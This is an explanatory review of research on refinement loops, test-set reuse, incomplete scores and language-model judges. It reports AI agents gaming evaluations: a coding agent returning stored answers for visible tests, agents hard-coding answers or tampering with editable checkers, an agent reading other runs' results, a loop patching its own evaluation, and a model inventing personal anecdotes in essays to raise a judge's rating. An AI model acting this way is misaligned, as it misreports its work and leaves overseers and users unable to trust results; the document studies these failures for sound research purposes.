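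Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with a loop that accepted the best-scoring revision in each round. They ran each method 30 times on a forest-cover classification task, with 200 rounds per run and the same 2,000 test cases throughout a run. The ordinary loop accepted 13 revisions per run, and about a fifth of them brought no gain on 50,000 held-out cases. REUSE accepted only 3.2 per run, all of them real improvements. Yet the final accuracy gains were almost equal, at 7.04 points for the ordinary loop and 7.02 for REUSE, and the ordinary loop's test score overstated its gain by only 0.43 points. The mistaken acceptances therefore did little harm to the final result. Strict testing matters more when each accepted change is costly or risky, or when people want to know which changes worked.

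### How much do agents learn from the test set?

Bertran and colleagues wanted to know why heavily reused benchmarks show so little overfitting. They suspected that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which would leave little room for details of the test set. This is easy to study with agents, because researchers can start a new one with no memory of the earlier search.

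They used eight datasets. Four were for predicting income from census data, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Two, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, were for recognising images. Agents used the last two to train an image generator and a language model.

An agent called the explorer edited a training program, trained a model, and received the model's score on the test set, repeating this for up to several hundred rounds. A second agent read the explorer's records and described the strategy behind each new best model in at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third agent, called the reproducer, received only this description and the training data, and had to rebuild the model. All three agents were Claude Opus models.

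The reproducer passed if its score on the test set was at most 5% worse, in relative terms, than the explorer's. With 32 tokens, it passed for 38 of the 41 models, and the three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The explorer's scores on the test set were also close to its scores on held-out cases for all eight datasets. In another experiment, a language-model recipe with about 30 non-standard settings performed just as well after being compressed to 16 tokens. At eight tokens, the description left out the batch size and other important settings, and performance fell sharply.

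Such short descriptions work because the reproducer already knows a lot about machine learning and needs only the choices that differ from common practice. They couldn't convey the final list from the guessing attack, because 4,000 arbitrary answers don't fit in 32 tokens.

The 5% criterion is lenient on some tasks, though. On film reviews, reproducers with a blank description reached 91.1% accuracy, and an explorer's final model in the one-bit experiment reached 94.3%. The relative difference is only about 3.5%, so a reproducer with no description might well have passed. The gene-expression task is more convincing, because reproducers with a blank description reached 61.8% and the explorer's final model in the one-bit experiment reached 74.9%.

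The formal guarantee for the reproducer's model is also weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are so many possible 32-token messages that the formula allows an error of about 20 points with 5,000 test cases. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose, since it treats meaningless strings of tokens as being as likely as real descriptions. The close match between explorer and reproducer is therefore mostly empirical evidence, and it gives no formal guarantee for the explorer's own model.

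In the experiment with one-bit feedback, explorers that learned only whether each model was a new best did as well as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better, on held-out cases from all eight datasets. With three runs per condition, small differences mean little, but the agents clearly didn't need precise scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between strategies that differ enough for a yes-or-no answer to distinguish them. On the five classification tasks, test and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the experiment's guaranteed intervals.

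Bertran and colleagues then tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers to maximise performance on the test set by any means and gave them the test cases and labels. For some tasks they also shrank the test set, to 200 images for CIFAR-10, or added wrong labels. The explorers trained on the test cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the test score was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out score.

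Given a 128-token description, the reproducer fell more than 5% short of the explorer in all 38 of those cases, and its performance followed the held-out score instead. It also fell short at six of the other 64 checkpoints. As a test for overfitting, compression therefore detected every case, with a false-positive rate of about 9%.

This was an easy test, because the explorers' gains came from training on data that the reproducers didn't have. An agent that overfits gradually, using scores alone, would be harder to catch, and none of the ordinary runs produced an example.

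### Competitions, benchmarks and tuning

Earlier studies of human researchers also found less adaptive overfitting than the theory allows. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Researchers had been tuning models on the old sets for almost a decade. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images.

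The pattern across models suggests that these drops were not caused by overfitting. If researchers had been fitting the old test images, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

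Kaggle provides a cleaner comparison because it usually splits its public and private test cases at random. Roelofs and colleagues studied 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of submissions, and found little sign of adaptive overfitting. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of it, but the effect was usually less than one percentage point of accuracy. Large gaps between public and private scores occurred mostly in competitions with very small test sets or non-random splits. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum.

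This is reassuring about large test sets, but Kaggle's entrants knew that hidden cases would decide the prize, so overfitting the public leaderboard could only hurt their chances. Most refinement loops have no such incentive against overfitting.

Reusing a small test set is riskier than reusing a large one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied searches over the settings of a learning algorithm, such as how fast it learns. They define *overtuning* as the amount by which the final choice does worse on new data than an earlier choice that the search abandoned. If the true error rate of the best-scoring settings so far goes from 20% to 15% and then to 16%, the overtuning is 1 percentage point, a fifth of the 5-point gain. A score can overstate how well the settings will do on new data without any overtuning, as long as it ranks them correctly.

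In data from seven earlier studies, about 60% of searches had no overtuning, but about 10% ended with settings worse than the default or the first ones tried. These figures leave out searches in which tuning made almost no difference. In the collection that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning. Averaging scores over repeated splits of the data cut the odds by more than a third. Longer searches increased the odds, but the effect levelled off.

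These searches tried settings at random or from a fixed grid, without using earlier scores, so the overtuning must have come from choosing among settings by noisy scores. AIRA2's designers blamed the same problem for their earlier agents' stalls. In a smaller comparison, Schneider and colleagues found that optimisers that use earlier scores to decide what to try next overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by less when they did. For searches of this length, using scores to guide proposals seems to add little overtuning.

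### When the test set is wrong

All the guarantees above limit the difference between a plan's score on the test cases and its average score on the population that supplied them. In the earlier formula M(p) = U(p) + b(p) + ε, they limit the chance error ε, even after many rounds of adaptation, but not the lasting error b(p), such as the closed bridge on the depot's map. The choice of population can also change the score substantially. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images for a new ImageNet test set, they recovered almost the original accuracy.

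The guarantees also assume the loop starts with no information about the test cases. A language model may have memorised some of them during training, especially from public benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, and one-bit feedback can't remove information the model already has. Bertran and colleagues saw no sign of memorisation in their experiments, but they recommend testing agents on data collected after the model's training ended.

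## Scores that leave out part of the aim, and loops that exploit the omission

A score can be precise and based on many fresh test cases, yet still measure only part of what people want. For example, AdaPlanBench's constraint check passed a plan that left a lamp broken. The damage from such an omission depends largely on whether the omitted feature competes with the scored ones.

### Features that share a limited resource

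*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a planner whose score covers only some of the features people value. People want more of every feature, but all the features draw on one limited resource.

In their example, a website recommends content. Its owners value ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and the outcome is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The score is the sum of revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. With an invented starting point, a planner that keeps raising the score might go through these stages:

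| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The early revisions help because revenue and engagement start so low that raising them does little harm. After the outcome peaks at 20, each further gain in the score does more harm than good. The last step raises the score by 0.14 but lowers the outcome by 1.86.

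Both omitted features end at their lowest possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this always happens if the planner settles on a best-scoring plan. If diversity were still above its minimum, the planner could raise the score by cutting diversity slightly and shifting the freed resource to revenue, so the plan could not have been the best-scoring one.

This doesn't always leave people worse off than they were. In the example no feature can fall below zero, so a website that started with an outcome of 12 would still gain. The main theorem concerns omitted features that can fall much further. Choose any level of outcome, however bad. If an omitted feature has a low enough floor, continued optimisation ends below that level. The theorem assumes that

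- people want more of every feature, and every feature uses some of the shared resource;
- the score rises with each feature that it includes, and nobody changes the score;
- the planner eventually gets as close as possible to the highest achievable score; and
- pushing any feature far enough, up or down, makes the plan either impossible or bad.

The last condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. It fails if features trade at a constant rate. For example, if giving up one unit of well-being always yields one unit of revenue, and people value the two equally, the planner can keep trading forever without changing the total value to people.

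A coding agent that speeds up a program by removing its safety checks makes the kind of trade the theorem describes. But many improvements help both scored and unscored features, as when fixing one bug makes several functions work. Most loops also stop long before reaching the highest possible score, perhaps while the outcome is still improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to make the planner leave the omitted features unchanged, so that a suitable score for the rest rises only when the outcome improves. This is hard because people may not be able to list everything they have omitted. The second is to change the score as the plan changes. At the start of the example, spending a little of the resource on revenue adds seven times as much value as spending it on diversity. In the third row the ratio is reversed, so people should by then be scoring diversity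 and well-being. Such updates keep improving the outcome if people make them often enough and the planner never sacrifices an omitted feature for nothing. If the planner might make such sacrifices, the only guaranteed protection is to switch it off immediately.

A score can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses scores that give some credit for an instrumental goal, which is valuable only because it leads to what people want. In its example, the flawed score gives 20 times as much credit for the real goal as for the instrumental one. But an agent that goes for the real goal then spends a very long time in a state that gives little credit, so its average score is low. The agent gets a higher average by staying at the instrumental goal.

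### Scores that no plan can game

Some incomplete scores are safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score *hackable* if one plan can score higher than another but have a worse outcome. If no such pair of plans exists, the score is *unhackable*, and raising it can never make the outcome worse.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a score hackable if it can rank a worse choice above a better one. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth 2. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because even though it leaves out the kitchen, it never ranks a worse choice of rooms above a better one.

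Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, but the score gives 1 for each. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning the kitchen, and is also worth more (2.5 against 2). If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the other two rooms still scores higher but is worth less. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that an omission is harmless if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing left in.

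These examples are safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it can also choose at random, and the score counts only the attic and bedroom. A robot that always cleans just the attic has a score of 1 and an outcome of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic half the time, has an average score of 0.5 and an average outcome of 1.5. The attic-only robot gets the higher score even though its outcome is worse.

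Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a planner can choose any mixture of actions, the only unhackable scores are those that rank all plans exactly as the outcome does and those that give every plan the same value, which are useless. Considering only plans with nearly the highest score doesn't help because, much as in the argument about diversity and revenue, the planner can lose a lot on an omitted feature in exchange for an arbitrarily small gain on a scored one.

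For any finite set of plans that differ in what they do, however, there is a useful, unhackable score that doesn't match the outcome's ranking. This theorem can apply to a refinement loop, which scores a finite number of plans, but it proves only that such a score exists. To check that a particular score is unhackable, people would need to know how the outcomes of all those plans compare.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a score as hackable even if no search would find the misranked plan. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one should specify how far the true outcome has to fall before it counts as hacking. A refinement loop doesn't need a score that ranks every plan correctly. Its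 usefulness depends on how often the revisions it accepts make the outcome worse, which has to be measured in experiments.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose visible tests leave out combinations of features that the specification requires. An agent receives the written specification and the visible tests, each of which covers one feature, and revises its program to pass them. Hidden tests cover the combinations. The 30 programming tasks range from a reader for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel, at about 110,000.

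For a database, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A hidden test might require all three in one query. A reference program passes both sets of tests, so every task can be solved. The benchmark's main measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. This is the proxy gap, with the hidden tests standing in for the outcome.

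In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests whichever model they used, but their results on hidden tests varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden results was larger for weaker models, though even the strongest had some gaps. Gaps also grew with task size, and the 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

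Program length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gaps (R² = 0.21). Longer programs also have fewer visible tests per line. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the longer programs contain nine times as much code. So the larger gaps may come from longer programs being harder to get right, from thinner testing, or from both.

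Zhao and colleagues compared three search strategies. Linear search always revises the latest program and returns the last one. Karpathy's autoresearch keeps the best-scoring program so far. AIDE, made by Weco AI, which also ran this study, grows a tree of programs and extends the most promising one. No strategy was reliably safer than the others. With the coding agent Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 points under all three. With Codex, AIDE produced the best hidden results and autoresearch had the largest gap. With the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE had the largest gap.

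More search didn't close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and the 90th-percentile gap often grew, though that alone doesn't prove that the programs got worse.

In one run, though, search clearly replaced a better program with a worse one. The task was to write a C compiler. Codex first wrote a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It later wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and returned stored answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it because it had the higher score.

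Making the visible tests more like the hidden ones can narrow the gap between visible and hidden test scores, but it can also widen it. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on an SQL database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that could build the right program but had no signal to do so, and may widen the gap when the combinations are hard to get right.

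### Gaming or failure to generalise

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between visible and hidden results a "reward hacking gap", but most of it came from ordinary bad engineering. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and far more cases where an agent had written features that worked separately but failed together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

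Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Countdown-Code* that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking, because ordinary mistakes can produce the same result.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave three coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and reviewed the suspicious solutions by hand. On 145 well-posed problems, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Four of the nine were honest attempts, two had answers to test cases written into the code, and three were shortcuts that handled many of the test cases without solving the general problem. Three other shortcuts passed all the held-out tests. Comparing visible and held-out results can therefore flag honest attempts as gaming and miss programs that exploit weak tests.

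Faulty tests made gaming much more common. On nine further problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or conflicted with the problem's rules, which can leave an agent with no honest way to pass. The three agents wrote in answers on nine of 27 attempts at these problems, compared with four of 435 attempts at the others.

Khalifa and colleagues designed a task in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and can edit both its solution and the code that checks it. A separate program can verify the arithmetic, so a wrong answer that passes the editable check must involve tampering. The researchers trained small models by rewarding them for passing the editable check. Without earlier fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to tamper.

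Khalifa and colleagues then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, before giving them the same reward training. One model that had previously been honest then tampered in more than 96% of its answers. When they removed the cheating examples, tampering stayed near zero and the model solved more problems. The same score can therefore be fairly safe with one proposer and very unsafe with another.

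Even carefully developed software can score lower on hidden tests than on visible ones without any agent cheating. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers used a standard suite of more than 900 test programs and did not optimise the compiler for SpecBench. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and this one accepted. The standard suite contains only valid programs, so it left out this part of a compiler's job.

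In SpecBench's compiler task, 61 of the 299 hidden tests concern invalid programs. The specification covers these programs, but the visible tests don't. Some of the gap between visible and hidden test scores therefore reflects this omission, which complicates the description of the hidden tests as combinations of visible features.

A 65-point gap is bad news for anyone who needs a working database, whatever caused it, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Denying agents access to the answers and the checking code helps prevent cheating, but it won't help them make two features work together. SpecBench mostly provides evidence that visible tests overstate how complete a program is, and much less evidence that agents set out to game the tests.

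### Gains that disappear in use

An earlier Weco AI study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, tested whether optimising working code brought any real benefit. On KernelBench, agents rewrote GPU kernels, small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The score was how much faster the new kernel ran by itself, and the real test was whether a complete model trained faster with it. On ALE-Bench, agents improved methods for problems such as scheduling and packing. The score came from a limited set of cases, and the real result came from the full hidden set.

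Across three models and thousands of search records, 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench raised the score without a real gain. The problem grew with longer search. On KernelBench, the gap between the success rate measured by the score and the real success rate rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

These figures show that the score was a poor guide to real benefit, but again they don't measure cheating. The study counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran faster in isolation but did not speed up training. If a kernel accounts for 2% of training time, an agent that legitimately makes it twice as fast saves only 1%, which normal timing variation could hide. Since longer searches find some isolated speedup on more tasks, the gap can grow even if agents never exploit the benchmark.

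The study also tried having the agent review its own gains. In each review, the model received the search history and judged whether it was exploiting quirks of the benchmark. If it judged that it was, the loop added a warning to later prompts. Some versions ran a review with a fixed probability after each step, and another ran one whenever the score reached a new best.

| Share of optimisations with only an apparent gain | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
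|---|---|---|
| No review | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Review with 10% probability | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| Review with 15% probability | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Review with 20% probability | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| Review after each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-Bench. When reviews were triggered at random, a 15% chance of review seemed to help on KernelBench, but 10% and 20% did not. No obvious mechanism would produce that pattern, so some of the differences are probably noise, especially on ALE-Bench, which had only ten problems. The loop still selected programs by the same score whatever the review concluded, so a warning could change what the agent proposed next but could not make the loop reject a high-scoring program.

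### A lineage in which gaming became rarer

The best evidence that selection on a score can reduce gaming also comes from Weco AI. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran one refinement loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent improved code on a set of tasks, guided by a public score. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrote the research agent's code. The outer loop kept a rewrite only if the new research agent's solutions did better on private data, averaged over all the tasks. The research agent never saw these private results.

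The run lasted eight days and produced 99 rewrites, of which the outer loop accepted seven. Srikanth and colleagues then tested three agents from this lineage on 38 combinations of a KernelBench kernel and a model to train with it. KernelBench had played no part in selecting the agents. The original agent gamed the score on 55% of the combinations, the agent from step 47 on 39%, and the final agent on 32%. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, gamed it on 39%.

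These rates are not comparable with the 73.8% in the earlier study, because these agents had 20 steps instead of 100 and the definition of gaming was different. A kernel counted as gaming if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation and then either crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there. An agent that found no speedup would have a gaming rate of zero, so a low rate doesn't show that an agent writes useful kernels.

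The sample is also small. The fall from 55% to 32%, or from 21 combinations to 12, is suggestive, but the final agent and the human-built one differ by only three combinations.

Still, the result makes sense given how the outer loop chose its agents. A research agent that fitted its solutions too closely to the public score would tend to do worse on the private data, and the outer loop would reject it. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score would have accepted them.

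Srikanth and colleagues did not establish which rewrites reduced gaming. The final agent's prompts include a reminder that private data will decide the result, and this reminder may have helped. The agent also has a rule that penalises unusually high scores, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

Another change fixed a scoring fault in one task, where a single failed case crashed the whole test. Srikanth and colleagues remark that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair also prevented crashes that would lower an agent's grade. The episode is a little worrying, since an agent that can patch its own evaluation might also be able to weaken it.

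Reusing the private data for 100 agents could have led to the adaptive overfitting described in the previous section, but results on four external benchmarks suggest that it did little harm. The final agent beat the original on all four and matched or beat the human-built agent on each. One benchmark involved improving a weather-forecasting program, a task unlike any used for selection.

### Noticing that a metric has stopped working

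If people can't build a better score in advance, a loop can compare its score with a second measurement as it runs. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that did this while training a 30-billion-parameter language model for a reasoning competition. In each of four rounds, eight agents tried different changes to the training data and methods. A ninth agent read a summary of the results and wrote the search policy for the next round. The system measured accuracy internally and also received scores from the competition's public leaderboard.

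| Round | Internal metric | Leaderboard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

For two rounds, the internal metric and the leaderboard score rose together. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest category. Accuracy on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, which raised the internal metric to a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. In another test, giving these puzzles less weight in training lowered their internal score but did not hurt the leaderboard score.

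The system then began looking for changes that might lower the internal metric but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the puzzle types in the training data. In round 4 the internal metric fell by four points and the leaderboard score rose by one. A hill-climbing loop that used only the internal metric would have rejected that result. The final model scored 0.86, just below the best human entry at 0.87, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

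The system deserves credit for finding where the metrics diverged and designing experiments around the divergence, but not for deciding which metric to trust. People had already given the ninth agent fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the difference between the two measures as a warning. Shi and colleagues, however, present the change in what the loop counted as evidence as the loop's own discovery.

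The loop also used the leaderboard in every round, so the leaderboard was no longer a held-out evaluation. A gain of 0.01 could partly reflect selection on the leaderboard, and Shi and colleagues report only one campaign. The method also fails if the second measurement leaves out the same part of the aim as the first.

### The same task with a weak metric and a stronger one

Askarbekuly and colleagues compared loops before and after fixing a metric's known weaknesses. The task came from an app that helps people memorise the Quran. A program receives an error-prone transcript of a recitation, identifies the verses and divides the text between them. It must also recognise recordings that contain no recitation. The score sums three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that does nothing scores 2.0.

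In the first study, the loop scored programs on the same recordings that the agents were using to improve them, and its error reports included the expected answers. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs. Claude Code's programs averaged 0.078 and Codex's averaged 0.007 (lower is better), but Codex had hard-coded between 19 and 41 verse identifiers into each program, many of them answers to particular recordings. Claude Code hard-coded none and stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, describing the remaining errors as unwinnable. Neither agent broke the written rules, which did not prohibit memorising answers.

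For the second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues kept 107 of the 258 recordings for a hidden test and told the agents about it. They also removed the expected answers from the error reports and isolated the runs from one another. One Codex run had read results from other runs through shared version-control files, so they discarded that attempt and repeated it.

With these changes, neither agent memorised any answers. On identifying and dividing verses, Codex's hidden-test error averaged 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code, although Askarbekuly and colleagues had expected Codex's programs to transfer badly. Codex still worked hard to raise its score, doing 20 or more experiments in two of its three runs, while Claude Code did 7 to 12. Once memorising no longer helped, this effort produced more general code.

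Codex still did worse on the full score, where lower is better, at 0.251 against 0.121. The reversal came entirely from one Codex program's mistake of treating a recording with no recitation as a recitation. The hidden test had only two recordings without recitation, so that error alone added 0.5 to the program's score. A metric can include every feature that people value and still measure one of them too poorly to be useful.

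The comparison can't show which of the four changes stopped the memorising, and three runs per agent are too few to generalise much about the agents. But the best program from the second study scored 0.079 on the hidden recordings, compared with 0.760 for the app's existing hand-built system. Nobody had tuned the old system for this metric, and Askarbekuly and colleagues chose the winner using the same hidden test, so the gap probably overstates the new program's advantage somewhat. They replaced the old system with the new program, keeping an automatic fallback to the old one.

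## Language models as judges of plans

No program can check most plans that people care about. A plan for a medical study has to fit the researchers' aims and budget, include suitable controls and allow for what could go wrong. Nobody has formally defined these qualities. Carrying out the study is the surest test, but it can take years and put patients at risk. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) add in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that nobody can build a simulator of medicine accurate enough to replace that test.

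A loop can prompt a language model to judge a plan. The prompt contains the plan and usually a rubric, a written list of qualities or requirements. Some judges rate each quality, often from 1 to 10. Others answer yes or no for each requirement, and the score is the share of requirements the plan meets. Many judges also write criticism, which goes into the proposer's next prompt along with the current plan, so the same judge supplies both the score and the advice on how to raise it.

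*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, the same parts as the map program's prediction in the first section. The biases include preferences for long answers, flattery and text that claims to be high quality. A loop is gaming the judge when its revisions increase the bias term.

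### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Suppose ten kinds of mistake can spoil a plan, all equally common in other writers' plans, and a model recognises eight of them. When it judges other writers' plans, it catches 80% of the mistakes. When it writes a plan itself, it avoids those eight kinds, so its plans contain only the two it doesn't recognise, and it catches none of its own mistakes. Testing the model on other writers' plans would therefore greatly overstate how well it judges plans in a self-refinement loop.

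Real models are less extreme, because they can detect some of their own mistakes on a second look. This is partly why self-critique helped on formal planning problems once the prompt made the model check every action. But revision tends to remove only the faults that the judge can detect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models as judges on multiple-choice questions by using one model's answers to mark the others'. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it would have chosen the same one. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, so a weak judge can also reject improvements that it can't recognise.

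*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own work even when they graded it against a rubric, and that more reasoning effort didn't help. By contrast, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that four capable models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked their own work down. It also found no significant link between a model's quality and its bias, so anyone who uses a model to judge its own work has to measure the bias for that model.

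### Essays that improved only for their judge

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) gave the first controlled demonstration that a self-refinement loop can raise a model's ratings while people using the same rubric see no improvement. The loop revised 23 college application essays written by people, rather than plans. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both judge and author. The judge rated each essay's style, depth, detail and grammar from 1 to 10, gave an overall score and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote the essay. Each essay went through five revisions, with each rewrite replacing the previous draft.

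The author and the judge each received either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange, which made four settings and 92 series of essays for each model. Pan and colleagues then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays. Three people graded each essay, and no grader saw two versions from the same series. For comparison, the same model also graded each essay without the earlier drafts and comments.

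GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. GPT-3.5's ratings then rose and stayed high, while the human ratings stalled and fell at the last revision. Both kept rising only on grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human ratings were rising by the end.

For GPT-3.5, the gap was statistically significant only when the judge and author saw the same amount of history, and it was larger with three shared rounds than with one. Pan and colleagues suggest that the judge and author are prone to the same shortcuts because they run on the same model, and that a shared history makes them more likely to misread the rubric in the same way.

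The judge without history was also GPT-3.5, with the same built-in blind spots, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the shared history must account for much of the inflation. Scoring each draft in a new conversation is an easy precaution, although the evidence for it comes from 23 essays and two models that are now very old.

In one of the published series, a small revision was enough to raise a score. A student had written about leading a school choral-speaking team, and the judge asked how the experience had shaped the student's leadership. The author reworded the opening and added two sentences saying that the experience taught the value of trust and influenced the student's leadership style. The rating for depth rose from 7 to 9. In the next round the author returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered depth to 8 and detail from 9 to 7, so some of the change in scores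 was noise.

In another series, GPT-4's feedback as judge included a request for personal examples, and its revisions as author added invented ones: a lonely semester at college and, one draft later, a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa. The depth rating rose from 7 to 9 to 10. The style rating also rose to 10, although the rubric's description of top marks for style includes honest writing. Each human grader saw only one version of an essay and so could not notice the invention, but the applicant would still be sending a false essay.

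Another 2024 study, led by Alexander Pan, found a harm that the score did not measure. As Jane Pan and colleagues describe it, a loop revised tweets to make them more engaging, using simulated people instead of real ones, and the tweets became more toxic. This harm would have occurred even if the engagement score had been perfectly accurate. In the essay experiment, by contrast, the judge inaccurately measured the qualities it was supposed to score.

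### Judging without a reference solution

A judge of plans usually has no reference solution to compare them with. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this situation using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each training question and judged them itself. Training then made answers like the accepted ones more likely and answers like the rejected ones less likely. The model never saw the answer key while writing or judging, and Zhou used the key only to audit the results.

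On 1,319 test problems, training raised the share of answers the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

The formulas for fallible checkers explain this result. If p is the share of correct answers, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, it accepts pt + (1 − p)f of all answers. It therefore overstates accuracy by

(1 − p)f − p(1 − t)

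which can't exceed 1 − p. Here t stayed at about 96% while f rose from 65% to 91%. The ratio t/f, which measures how much an acceptance improves the odds that an answer is right, fell from about 1.5 to 1.07, so the judge's verdict had become almost worthless.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step before it answered. When the model reasoned normally, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. A judge has little room to overstate accuracy when the planner is usually right, but people most want a judge for difficult plans, which the planner often gets wrong.

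Other judges accepted many of the same wrong answers, as these figures from one of the three training runs show:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

Llama accepted fewer wrong answers than the model itself did, but Gemma accepted more, so a judge from another company isn't always stricter. All three families also share some blind spots. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, it learned to do so, but its accuracy still didn't improve. With Gemma as both planner and judge, however, the inflation appeared in only three of five training runs.

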